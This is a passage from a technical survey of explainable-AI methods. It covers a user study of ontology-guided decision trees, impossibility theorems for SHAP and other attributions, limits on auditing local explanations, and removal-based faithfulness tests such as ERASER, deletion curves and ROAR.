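$$IG'(X)=\bigl(1-IC(X)\bigr)\,IG(X),\qquad IC(X)=1-\frac{\log|\text{sub}(X)|}{\log|\text{sub}(T)|},$$

where $|\text{sub}(X)|$ is the number of concepts that fall under $X$ and $|\text{sub}(T)|$ is the number in the whole ontology. In a toy ontology with 13 concepts, "entity" has 12 under it and retains nearly all its information gain. "Loan applicant" has 2 and retains only 27%. A feature that is missing from the ontology gets an information gain of zero, so it can never appear in the tree.

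Confalonieri and colleagues used two small neural networks, one for loan decisions and one for diagnosing heart disease, and wrote an ontology of just under 30 concepts for each. From each network they extracted small, medium and large decision trees with Trepan and again with Trepan Reloaded, twelve in all. They recruited 63 volunteers from students, friends and acquaintances. Of these, 28 had doctorates and 47 already knew something about decision trees.

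Each volunteer worked with the trees for one of the two networks and didn't know which trees had been built with an ontology. In a classification task, volunteers used a tree to classify a described case. In an inspection task, they judged statements such as whether education can affect a particular applicant's result. In an "empowerment" task, they said what a rejected applicant could do to change the decision.

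| | Trepan | Trepan Reloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Classification: correct answers | 87% | 94% |
| Classification: average time | 43 s | 24 s |
| Inspection: correct answers | 78% | 90% |
| Inspection: average time | 28 s | 21 s |
| Empowerment: correct answers | 49% | 67% |
| Empowerment: average time | 117 s | 58 s |
| Fidelity, loan network | 92.75% | 92.64% |
| Fidelity, heart network | 89.25% | 88.17% |

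The volunteers did better on every task with the ontology-guided trees. They were also more confident and rated those trees as easier to understand. The ontology-guided trees were slightly simpler in structure, but the advantage in the classification and inspection tasks remained after Confalonieri and colleagues adjusted for complexity. In their statistical model of the empowerment task, accuracy improved only for loans.

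This comparison of fidelity is fairer than the one for Doctor XAI because it used the same test records for both kinds of tree. The loss was tiny, and the two figures for the heart network correspond exactly to 83 and 82 matches out of 93 patients, so the whole difference there may be one patient.

The study tested whether volunteers could read a tree correctly, but not whether they could predict the network's decisions. We can roughly estimate how well they would predict them by assuming that people misread trees as often as they did in the classification task, that the trees have the average fidelity from the table, and that the two kinds of error are independent. A person using a Trepan tree would then predict the network's decision correctly about 80% of the time, and a person using a Trepan Reloaded tree about 86% of the time. On these assumptions, the gain in readability outweighs the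 slight loss in fidelity, so a practitioner who wanted people to anticipate the network's decisions would have a reason to choose the ontology-guided tree.

The tree's reasons deserve less trust. In the loan example, the ontology did not include credit history or education, so Trepan Reloaded left both out of the tree. If the network relies on credit history, no tree from this algorithm can show it. Average fidelity for loans was still 92.64%, almost the same as for trees that could use every feature. The network may not need credit history, or other features may substitute for it well enough on these records. Fidelity can't distinguish these two possibilities, just as it couldn't expose the income-only surrogate in the earlier loan example.

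Gender raises the opposite problem. It comes first in the small ontology-guided loan tree, partly because "gender" is a more general concept in the ontology than "is married" or "is self-employed". People tend to assume that the top feature in a tree is the most important. Confalonieri and colleagues suggest that extracted trees could help detect discrimination, and they give gender in these trees as an example. An auditor who followed this suggestion would have to remember that gender is at the top partly because of choices people made when building the ontology.

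The results for readers also may not generalize to other trees. The study used only six pairs, and its statistical analysis accounted for differences between participants but not between trees. The results therefore support only the claim that these volunteers understood these six ontology-guided trees better. Another ontology, perhaps one written by someone with no stake in the result, could rank the features differently and produce trees that are no easier to read.

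### What the three studies support together

The studies moderately support the idea that domain knowledge makes explanations easier to use. All the evidence from people comes from Trepan Reloaded. Its findings probably apply to other short rules and trees with familiar concepts, but it's less clear that they apply to Doctor XAI, where the reader has to interpret a list of dated disease codes and ten predictions at once. SeXAI also shows that when a system names the dish first and then looks up its contents, each wrong name causes several errors in the contents.

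The evidence for greater faithfulness is much weaker. In all three systems, people wrote the ontology to organise medicine, food or lending, and it did not come from the network. Doctor XAI uses it to select which codes are removed together, SeXAI to select which attributes accompany a dish, and Trepan Reloaded to select which features a tree may include. These choices make the explanation match how people think, which may differ from how the network works. The scores would not reveal a mismatch, because Doctor XAI's synthetic test patients have the same grouping as its training data, SeXAI's labels come from the same ontology as its explanations, and Trepan Reloaded's trees can match the network's outputs while omitting a feature it uses.

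An experiment could measure both things at once by giving doctors an explanation, showing them real patients whom the explainer had not used, and asking them to predict the network's output. Some pairs of patients would differ in a single code within one ICD-9 group, so that a rule naming the wrong code in the group would lead the doctors to wrong predictions. None of the three studies did this, and in 2023 Confalonieri and Guizzardi still listed evaluating how well people understand ontology-based explanations, and how effective those explanations are, among the field's open challenges.

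## What theorems say an explanation can and cannot convey

Cynthia Rudin, who favours models that are readable by design, argued in 2019 that any explanation simpler than the model it explains must be wrong somewhere. A surrogate that matched the black box's output on every input could replace it. Any other surrogate misdescribes the model on at least one input, and the reader usually can't tell which.

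The argument applies to a surrogate that returns an output for every input, but many explanations cover only some inputs. Suppose a bank's model refuses everyone who has missed two payments. An explanation that states this rule is far simpler than the model and true of every applicant it covers. It omits how the model treats everyone else, but this doesn't make it false. However, readers draw conclusions about cases the explanation doesn't cover, and Subhash and colleagues warn that partial information can lead to wrong inferences just as incorrect information can. Most of the theorems published since 2022 concern these inferences. They assume a perfectly computed explanation and establish what a reader can conclude from it about the model.

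### Every approximation fails in some neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove a version of Rudin's claim for local explanations. They first show that eight common methods all look for a simple function $g$ that imitates the black box $f$ around the input $x_0$:

$$g^*=\arg\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\;\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\mathcal Z}\;\ell(f,g,x_0,\xi)$$

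Here $\mathcal G$ is the set of simple functions allowed, which are linear for these eight methods. Each method perturbs the input with random noise $\xi$, whose distribution $\mathcal Z$ defines the neighbourhood, and $\ell$ measures the mismatch between $f$ and $g$. LIME and Kernel SHAP both switch features on and off and compare the outputs of $f$ and $g$, but they weight the combinations of features differently. The plain gradient method adds a tiny amount of noise and compares slopes. Integrated gradients also compares slopes, but it shrinks the whole input by a random factor between 0 and 1. The methods disagree because they approximate the model in different neighbourhoods and measure error differently.

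Their "no free lunch" theorem uses the quantity $d(f,\mathcal G)$, the largest error that the best simple function makes over all inputs. However well $g^*$ fits in its own neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d(f,\mathcal G)$. This is because $g^*$ is one of the simple functions, and even the best of them has an error of $d(f,\mathcal G)$ somewhere. So $g^*$ has an error at least that large on some input, and therefore in any neighbourhood that contains that input.

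For example, let $f(x)=x^2$ for $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, and let the explanation be a straight line. The line with the smallest maximum error is the horizontal one at 0.5, which is off by at most 0.5. The tangent at $x=1$ is $2x-1$. It is accurate near $x=1$, but at $x=-1$ it gives $-3$ when the right answer is $1$.

This supports Rudin only weakly, because the neighbourhood where the explanation is inaccurate can be far from the input. Someone who asked about inputs near 1 has no reason to care about the tangent's value at $-1$. Han and colleagues conclude that two explanations can disagree even when each is accurate in its own domain, and that looking for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood is futile.

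The theorem does not apply when the black box is itself one of the simple functions, since $d(f,\mathcal G)$ is then zero. Han and colleagues therefore propose, as a minimum standard, that a method should recover a linear model exactly. With continuous inputs, the plain gradient meets this standard, and so does SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients at many slightly jittered copies of the input. LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients instead return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. Methods that only switch features on and off can also miss an effect completely. For example, if the model is $\sin(\pi x)$, the input is $x=1$ and "off" means $x=0$, the output is 0 both times, even though the slope at $x=1$ is about $-3.1$.

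### One attribution for opposite behaviours

An explanation could still be reliable at the input itself, which is where people most want to use it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this fails for a family of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients. The family has two defining properties. Completeness is another name for efficiency, with the change in output measured from the model's average output on the baseline $\mu$:

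$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x)-\mathbb E_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X)$$

If a model is a sum of one function per feature, a linear attribution method gives each feature the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Even with a single feature, SHAP and integrated gradients can give the same attribution for two models that respond in opposite ways to a small change in the input. Suppose each model predicts a patient's improvement from the dose of a drug, the baseline is a dose of 0, and the patient takes 2 units. Model A predicts an improvement of half the dose. Model B predicts an improvement equal to the dose up to 1.5 units, and 3 minus the dose beyond that. Both models predict 0 at the baseline and 1 at the patient's dose, so completeness forces both methods to give the dose an attribution of 1. Yet a slightly higher dose would raise the predicted improvement under model A and lower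 it under model B.

The theorem generalizes this. Fix an input, a feature, a radius $\delta$, and any two ways the output might behave as the feature moves by up to $\delta$, such as rising and falling. A user sees the attribution and decides between the two behaviours by any rule at all, including rules that toss a coin. Call the rule's specificity the lowest probability, over all models with the first behaviour, that it chooses correctly, and its sensitivity the same for the second behaviour. Then for every complete and linear method,

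$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

A rule that correctly identifies every rising model at least 90% of the time must have some falling model that it correctly identifies at most 10% of the time. Random guessing can achieve these same rates.

The proof assumes that the baseline includes some values outside the interval around the input. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any chosen behaviour inside the interval with a piecewise linear path outside it, as ordinary neural networks can. Bilodeau and colleagues keep the model fixed near the input and change it at baseline values outside the interval until the average output has whatever value they want. If the model uses only one feature, that feature's attribution is $f(x)-\mathbb E f(X)$, so they can give the attribution any value. Two models with opposite behaviour near the input can then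 receive the same attribution, and no rule based on the attribution can tell them apart.

SHAP's attribution of 1 can fairly be defended as correct, because going from no drug to 2 units does raise the prediction by 1. It doesn't measure the effect of a small further change, such as from 2 units to 2.1, but people use such numbers to judge those effects too. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. However, the output can still depend on a feature whose attribution is zero.

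The theorem covers the worst case, and such awkward models may be rare. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with the family $f(x)=ax^n-x$ at the input $x=1$, where $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution. They state that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for between 25% and 50% of these models, provided that the average of $X^n$ over the baseline is between 0.5 and 1. That condition does not seem to be enough. For $n=2$ and a baseline with mean 0 and mean square 0.6, direct calculation shows that the signs differ for about 30% of models. If the baseline is instead fixed at 0.8, which also meets the condition, they differ for only about 2%. In this family, then, the signs rarely differ when the baseline is close to the input.

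Their experiments are better evidence about typical models. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 test examples from each dataset, they used the attributions to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. They checked these judgments by moving the feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

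The theorem does not apply to linear models, and a question about a small enough change has a reliable answer in the gradient. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking a precise question and then running the model to answer it. Suppose the model is $L$-Lipschitz, which means that its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the input. The user wants to know whether moving one feature by up to $\delta$ ever changes the output by $\varepsilon$ or more. A change that large can't hide in a very narrow spike, so random queries soon run into it. After $n$ queries the chance of detecting it is

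$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

and the test never gives a false alarm. With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five queries are enough for a 92% chance. The cost rises exponentially with the number of features that move together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 queries for ten. Knowing that the model is Lipschitz does not rescue SHAP or integrated gradients, because the counterexamples can be Lipschitz too.

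Bilodeau and colleagues also summarize a related theorem by Hidde Fokkema and colleagues about applicants close to a decision boundary. The right advice for them can switch abruptly from raising a feature to lowering it. A method whose attributions change continuously from one applicant to the next can't switch abruptly, so it can fail near the switch.

### Shapley values for features that play no part

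Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argue that Shapley values can give credit to features that are irrelevant to the output. They call a set of features logically sufficient if fixing those features at their actual values guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is irreducible if removing any feature makes it insufficient. In their definition, a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one irreducible sufficient set.

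Their simplest example is a formula with three binary features, in which an irrelevant feature gets a non-zero Shapley value. Adding one more feature produces a wrong ranking as well. Suppose a bank's model flags a payment as suspicious according to

$$\kappa=(r\wedge b\wedge l)\vee(\neg r\wedge a),$$

where $r$ means that the customer is a regular, $b$ that the payment is big, $l$ that it is late at night, and $a$ that it goes abroad. The model flags regulars only for big payments late at night, and it flags new customers for any payment abroad. A regular customer sends a small payment abroad at noon, and the model does not flag it. "Regular and small" is sufficient for this result, and so is "regular and not late". No irreducible set includes the destination. If absent features are equally likely to be 0 or 1, the Shapley values are:

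| Feature | This payment | Relevant? | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular customer | yes | yes | −0.333 |
| Big | no | yes | −0.083 |
| Late at night | no | yes | −0.083 |
| Abroad | yes | no | +0.125 |

The irrelevant feature, "abroad", outranks two relevant ones. Its credit comes from the half of the orders in which it is added before "regular". In those orders, the calculation is still averaging over regular and new customers when "abroad" is added, and specifying that the payment goes abroad raises the average output by 0.25. In the other half, "abroad" adds nothing, so its average contribution is 0.125.

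The misranking can be more extreme. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves by construction that, for any number of features from four upwards, there is a Boolean function for which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value. Huang and Marques-Silva also found relevant features with a Shapley value of zero.

A defender of Shapley values could reply that this definition of relevance is too narrow. In the bank example, the customer's status matters only because the payment goes abroad, since the model would pass a domestic payment from a new customer too. The value of 0.125 also correctly measures how much learning the destination moves the expected output, averaged over all orders in which the features can be revealed. The value depends on the baseline as well, and "abroad" would get exactly zero if every baseline payment came from a regular customer.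 These replies show that the value has a coherent meaning, but they don't help a customer who reads the ranking as a list of what guaranteed the decision, because the ranking puts the destination above the size and the time.

Huang and Marques-Silva also compared the SHAP software's output with exact Shapley values on classifiers for which exact computation is feasible. The values essentially never matched, and the feature rankings almost never did. This weakens any defence of SHAP that relies on the mathematical properties of exact Shapley values.

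They propose instead to score features by listing all the irreducible sufficient sets, which gives nonzero scores to all relevant features, and only those. The listing is slow for complex models. They argue that any variant of Shapley values that respected relevance would probably be slow to compute too, even for a class of logical circuits on which ordinary Shapley values are quick to compute.

### How far an explanation narrows down the model

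Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask a more general question: how much does an explanation help someone narrow down what the model could be? Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of models that the reader considers possible beforehand. Learning the output for the input $x_0$ reduces it to $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$, the models that give that output. The explanation reduces it further to $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$, the models for which the same explanation would also be correct. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if

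$$R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}})<R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}),\qquad R_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E\,\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i).$$

The Rademacher complexity $R_n$ measures how closely the best function in a set can match random labels $\sigma_i$ on $n$ randomly drawn inputs $x_i$, where each label is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. It is high if, for almost any pattern of labels, the set contains a function that matches it. An explanation is informative only if it rules out enough models to lower $R_n$. An "explanation" that merely repeats the model's output is perfectly faithful but uninformative, because it rules out no models.

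Their main results depend on which models the reader considers possible:

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | a function with bounded gradients that change at a bounded rate |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with some exceptions | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
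| Counterfactual from a local search | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with no exceptions | | a tree of any depth |
| Nearest possible counterfactual | | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

The proof for gradients takes a function that matches the coin-toss labels and changes it only inside a tiny ball around $x_0$, so that it has the required gradient at $x_0$. The ball is small enough to miss all $n$ sampled inputs, so requiring this gradient does not change how well the function matches the labels.

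This trick doesn't work for SHAP, which depends on the model's outputs over much more of the input space. But the SHAP values at $x_0$ depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with $x_0$. When features are continuous, randomly drawn inputs almost never do. A deep enough tree can therefore put each sampled input in its own small box with any label, and set its outputs elsewhere to produce the required SHAP values.

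The explanations in the last two rows of the table avoid this limitation because each guarantees the model's output across a whole region. An anchor with no exceptions guarantees that the model gives the same output throughout the anchor's region, except possibly on a set of inputs with zero probability. The nearest possible counterfactual guarantees that every input closer to the original gets the same output as the original. Practical software doesn't give the counterfactual guarantee, because it searches for a nearby input with a different output and can't be sure it has found the nearest one.

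Günther and colleagues conclude that unless a developer vouches that the model is simple or the explanation is stable, "one cannot deduce any tangible information" from current local explanations. This goes further than their theorems. A customer who knows that an anchor holds for 95% of the applicants who meet its conditions can predict the decision for the next such applicant with a 95% chance of being right. A bank's model is fixed before that applicant arrives, but Rademacher complexity allows the function to be chosen after the sample is known. The anchor still counts as uninformative because a deep tree can make exceptions for the particular applicants in the sample.

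SHAP values also convey something definite, because by completeness anyone who knows the output and all the SHAP values can work out the model's average output exactly. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative even for sums of deep one-feature trees. For those models SHAP reports each feature's contribution exactly, so it's hard to see what more an attribution could do. Their definition of informativeness is best read as a test of whether an explanation limits what the model could do on other inputs in the worst case. A regulator looking for hidden exceptions needs to know that, but an applicant may need to know less.

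A developer can make explanations informative by disclosing more, for example a limit on the model's complexity, such as the depth of a tree, or a guarantee that within a distance $r$ of the input the explanation changes no faster than a stated rate. For models with bounded gradients, a gradient with such a guarantee is informative, while the gradient alone is not. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that local explanations without such additions would be appropriate under the European Union's AI Act, whose Article 86 establishes a right to an explanation. They leave open how much information is enough for practical use, since their definition only covers whether an explanation is informative, not how informative it is.

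### Checking explanations from outside

A reader who distrusts the company must also check whether its explanations describe its model. Günther and colleagues give an example in which two features are always equal, as height in centimetres and height in inches would be after rescaling. The usual version of SHAP mixes values from different people, so it runs the model on invented people whose two heights differ. A company could alter the model's outputs for these invented people and change the SHAP values without changing any real decision.

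*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies what an outside auditor could detect. The auditor might be a group of job applicants who pool their results. The auditor sees $n$ randomly drawn cases, each with the model's decision and the company's explanation, but can't run the model. Each explanation consists of a region $R_x$ around the case $x$ and a simple classifier $g_x$ that is supposed to match the model there. An anchor has this form, and gradients and LIME fit it approximately. The local loss is the share of cases in the region on which $g_x$ and the model disagree. The auditor wants to estimate how many explanations have a local loss above a threshold $\gamma$.

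The difficulty depends on the locality $\lambda$, the smallest probability that a random case falls inside an explanation's region. If each region covers one applicant in 100,000 and the auditor has 10,000 applicants, a typical region contains nobody except the applicant it was made for. The auditor then has nothing to compare the explanation with. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for any auditing procedure there are a model and an explainer that defeat it at least a third of the time, unless the number of cases exceeds

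$$\frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{1-c_1\epsilon}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error the auditor will tolerate and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. The requirement thus grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$.

The proof has to account for an auditor who combines weak evidence from many regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg do this by choosing the model at random from a collection carefully built so that an auditor who sees fewer than a certain number of cases in a region learns nothing from them about which model was chosen. They also describe an auditing procedure that succeeds with a number of cases proportional to $1/\lambda$, so the bound can't be much improved.

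With many features, the regions may have to be extremely small. Their constructed example has data on three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, where the model gives one label to the middle sphere and the other label to the inner and outer ones. If a linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere uses a ball as its region, it either disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of the cases in the region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data. For $d=20$ this is less than one case in a billion. They argue that explanations of real images are similarly local, but they don't measure this. They accept that anchors can be auditable on tables with few features, where the regions can be large.

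SHAP falls outside this framework because it is unclear which region a set of Shapley values describes, or which simple classifier it implies. The theorem therefore does not apply to SHAP, but an auditor also has no definite claim of this kind to check.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think the only solution is to give auditors more access to the model. An auditor who can run the model on inputs of their choice doesn't have to wait for another applicant to fall inside a tiny region. They can create cases there and compare the outputs with the explanation, provided the company supplies the same model it uses for real decisions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider this check necessary but not sufficient for trust, because an explanation that passes could still mislead people in other ways.

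## Tests that remove or change parts of the input

An auditor who can run a model can test its explanations by experiment. Suppose a heat map attributes the output "goldfish" mostly to one patch of a photograph. If the patch mattered, removing it should change the output, so the auditor blanks it out, runs the model again and measures how far the probability of "goldfish" falls.

This test doesn't rely on human opinion about which parts of the input the model should use. Researchers have often scored heat maps by whether the hottest point falls inside a box that people drew around the object. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) object that such a score measures agreement with people. If a classifier recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, a heat map that highlights the road is correct but gets a lower score.

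### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, define two removal scores for rationales. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its original output on the text $x$. Let $r$ be the rationale and $x\setminus r$ the text without it. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r).$$

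Comprehensiveness is high if the model's confidence falls when the rationale is removed, which suggests that the rationale contains what the prediction depended on. Sufficiency compares the model's confidence on the full text with its confidence on the rationale alone. A low sufficiency score is better, because it means the rationale supports the output almost as well as the full text does.

The AND and OR loan models show how the two scores differ. The applicant has both features, and the rationale names only the first. Removing a feature sets it to 0.

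| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both features | 1 | 1 |
| Output without feature 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Comprehensiveness | 1 | 0 |
| Output with feature 1 alone | 0 | 1 |
| Sufficiency score | 1 | 0 |

A rationale that names only one of the two features is comprehensive but not sufficient for AND, and sufficient but not comprehensive for OR. The two scores therefore distinguish these models, even though their Shapley values are identical. But a rationale that names both features gets the ideal scores for both models (1 for comprehensiveness and 0 for sufficiency), so the scores no longer distinguish them.

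To score an attribution instead of a rationale, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words in turn and average the results. They also score random rankings for comparison. These are some of their averages, with comprehensiveness first and sufficiency second:

| Ranking of words | Film reviews | Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | Clinical trial reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.105 / 0.583 | −0.002 / −0.023 |
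| Gradient | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.180 / 0.472 | 0.046 / −0.138 |
| LIME | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.437 / 0.389 | 0.006 / −0.128 |
| Random | 0.058 / 0.330 | 0.081 / 0.487 | −0.001 / −0.026 |

On film reviews, all three methods clearly beat random ranking. On sentence pairs, attention is slightly better than random by comprehensiveness but worse by sufficiency. On the trial reports, the model performs poorly, and most comprehensiveness scores are close to zero. The negative sufficiency scores there mean that the model's confidence was higher with only the selected words than with the whole report.

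LIME does well on most of the seven datasets, but it has an advantage because it computes its attributions by deleting words and watching the output, which is also how the test scores them. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) mentions Value Zeroing as an extreme case. This method directly measures how the prediction changes when a feature is set to zero, so in theory no other method should beat it on deletion tests that score the same change. The paper's own evaluation instead records how often the model's answer flips, which weakens this advantage.

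### Deletion and insertion curves

For images, Petsiuk and colleagues remove pixels step by step, starting with those the heat map ranks highest, and plot the probability of the original class against the share of pixels removed. A good heat map makes this deletion curve fall steeply, which leaves a small area under it. For the insertion curve, they start from an image without detail and restore the highest-ranked pixels first, so a good heat map produces a steep rise and a large area.

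The evaluator must choose what replaces a removed pixel, and each option has drawbacks. If an insertion test restores an oval patch of pixels to a plain grey canvas, the classifier may classify the image as a balloon. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore start insertion from a blurred copy of the photograph, which raises every method's score. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

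*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that the deletion curve favours sharp heat maps, while the insertion curve favours spread-out ones because they restore useful secondary detail early. In its comparisons, RISE, which makes smooth maps, does especially well on insertion, and the paper's own method does best on deletion. The paper treats deletion as preferable because it starts from the real photograph, whereas insertion starts from an image very unlike it.

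### Infidelity, and how the perturbation picks the winner

The scores so far use only the ranking of the features or a selected subset. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, also test the numbers. They treat an attribution $\phi$ as a forecast. If an evaluator changes the input $x$ by subtracting $I$, the attribution forecasts that the output $f$ will fall by $I^\top\phi$, the sum of each feature's change multiplied by its attribution. Infidelity is the average squared error of this forecast over a chosen distribution of changes:

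$$\text{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb E_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^\top\phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

In both of the earlier loan models, the Shapley attribution is 0.5 for each feature. If the evaluator removes one feature at a time, the predicted fall in the output is always 0.5. The actual fall is 1 for AND and 0 for OR, so infidelity is 0.25 in both cases. Attributions of (1, 1) for AND and (0, 0) for OR would have zero infidelity. If the evaluator always removes both features together, the Shapley attribution has zero infidelity for both models, as does any other pair of numbers that adds up to 1, such as 7 and −6.

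Yeh and colleagues prove this kind of result in general. The gradient is the attribution with the least infidelity for tiny changes to single features. When whole features are removed one at a time, the best attribution multiplied by the input equals the drop in output that each removal causes. When groups of features are drawn with suitable weights and removed, this product equals the Shapley values. Yeh and colleagues regard the link between perturbations and attributions as a strength, because a new perturbation can lead to a new explanation method. For photographs, they propose removing square patches, since scattered missing pixels lose little information when their neighbours remain. But the link also lets an evaluator make any of several well-known methods come first by choosing the perturbation that suits it.

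### Inputs that the model has never seen

A photograph with a tenth of its pixels painted grey is unlike anything in an ordinary training set. If a model is less accurate on such photographs, the missing pixels may have held information it was using, or the model may handle unfamiliar images badly.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) took a network that classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant. The network's accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network couldn't use it in that form.

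Replacing the grey with something more natural, even a realistic background generated by software, does not resolve the problem. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compares ways of filling in removed pixels and finds that the methods that remove more information also push images out of distribution faster. The paper adds that an insertion test starts with an out-of-distribution image, so the best scores go to the heat maps that bring the image back into distribution in the fewest steps.

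An attribution computed against a black baseline describes how the photograph differs from a black image. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) points out that most attribution methods depend on a baseline in this way, so replacing the removed part with something else, even something realistic, can bias the test. Using a generative model to fill in the missing part also gives the evaluator less control over what has changed.

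### Retraining and what it costs

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). For each explanation method, they compute a heat map for every photograph in the training and test sets and replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour. They then train a new network from scratch on the altered training set and measure its accuracy on the altered test set. Because the new network was trained on images altered in the same way, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. Removing the pixels ranked highest by plain gradients or integrated gradients reduced accuracy no more than removing random pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy gradient maps, identified pixels whose removal reduced accuracy far more.

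Retraining requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods at five levels of removal and trained five networks for each combination, or 450 training runs per dataset. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared only eight methods but still had to use CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images, instead of ImageNet.

The more serious drawback, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that ROAR tests a different model from the one the explanation describes. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. But accuracy can stay the same even when the original model relied on what was removed. In the earlier bank example, high income and house ownership always go together. If the bank's model uses income alone, an explanation that names income is correct. Yet when ROAR deletes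 income and trains a new model, that model learns the same decisions from house ownership, and accuracy doesn't change. Hooker and colleagues reply that accuracy will drop sharply once the last of the redundant features is removed. In this example, that happens only when both features are gone, and an explanation that wrongly named house ownership would produce the same accuracy curve.

Their own artificial dataset raises the same difficulty. Each example has 16 features that share a common noise, and four of them also carry a weak signal about the label. Hooker and colleagues fit a least-squares model and remove the twelve features without a signal first, which they consider the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy falls quickly, and they count this as a failure of the ordinary test. But a least-squares model will generally give those twelve features weight, because they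 help it estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the other four. The ordinary test therefore correctly shows that the fitted model depends on the twelve features, even though, as ROAR indicates, they carry no information about the label by themselves.

A ROAR score can improve for reasons unrelated to the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed a random half of each picture of a bird. Retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered, but only 28% when they formed a single rectangle. Neither choice used any information about a model, yet by ROAR's standard the rectangle is a far better explanation. They then blurred the heat maps from several established methods, which makes the removed areas more compact. The ROAR score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons with one kind of blurring and in 74 with another.

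Song and colleagues argue that blurring a finished heat map can't add information about the model, so the better score isn't evidence of a better explanation. Smoothing may still make a noisy map more accurate, however. Yeh and colleagues found that averaging an explanation over nearby inputs, a different kind of smoothing, often lowered its infidelity. The random rectangles are stronger evidence that ROAR rewards compact shapes, because this objection doesn't apply to them. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already raised the possibility that ROAR favors such shapes. Smoothing the paper's own heat maps improved their ROAR results to the level of two competing methods with smoother maps.

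Later remedies are designed to avoid repeated training. ROAD, which Yao Rong and colleagues proposed in 2022, replaces each missing pixel with a noisy average of its neighbours. The shape of the hole then reveals less about the object, and the evaluator can keep the original network. ROAD requires much less computation than ROAR, but Song and colleagues found the same bias in it. Blurring improved the score in 76 and 78 of the 81 comparisons.

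F-Fidelity (2024) fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing, so that it can handle incomplete inputs, and limits how much each test removes. The same fine-tuned copy can be used to test every explanation method. However, fine-tuning may spread the copy's reliance over more features than the original model relied on, and the test would then understate how much the original depended on any one of them.

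### Do the scores agree with one another?

In 2020, Richard Tomsett and colleagues evaluated scores for heat maps the way psychologists evaluate questionnaires. Psychologists check whether a questionnaire gives consistent results and whether its parts measure the same thing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that, in the Tomsett study, several popular scores correlate only weakly with each other, and a method ranked first by one score is often ranked last by another. Some scores also depend strongly on settings whose effects their inventors had not documented. The 2026 paper concludes that researchers should report several scores and the disagreements among them.

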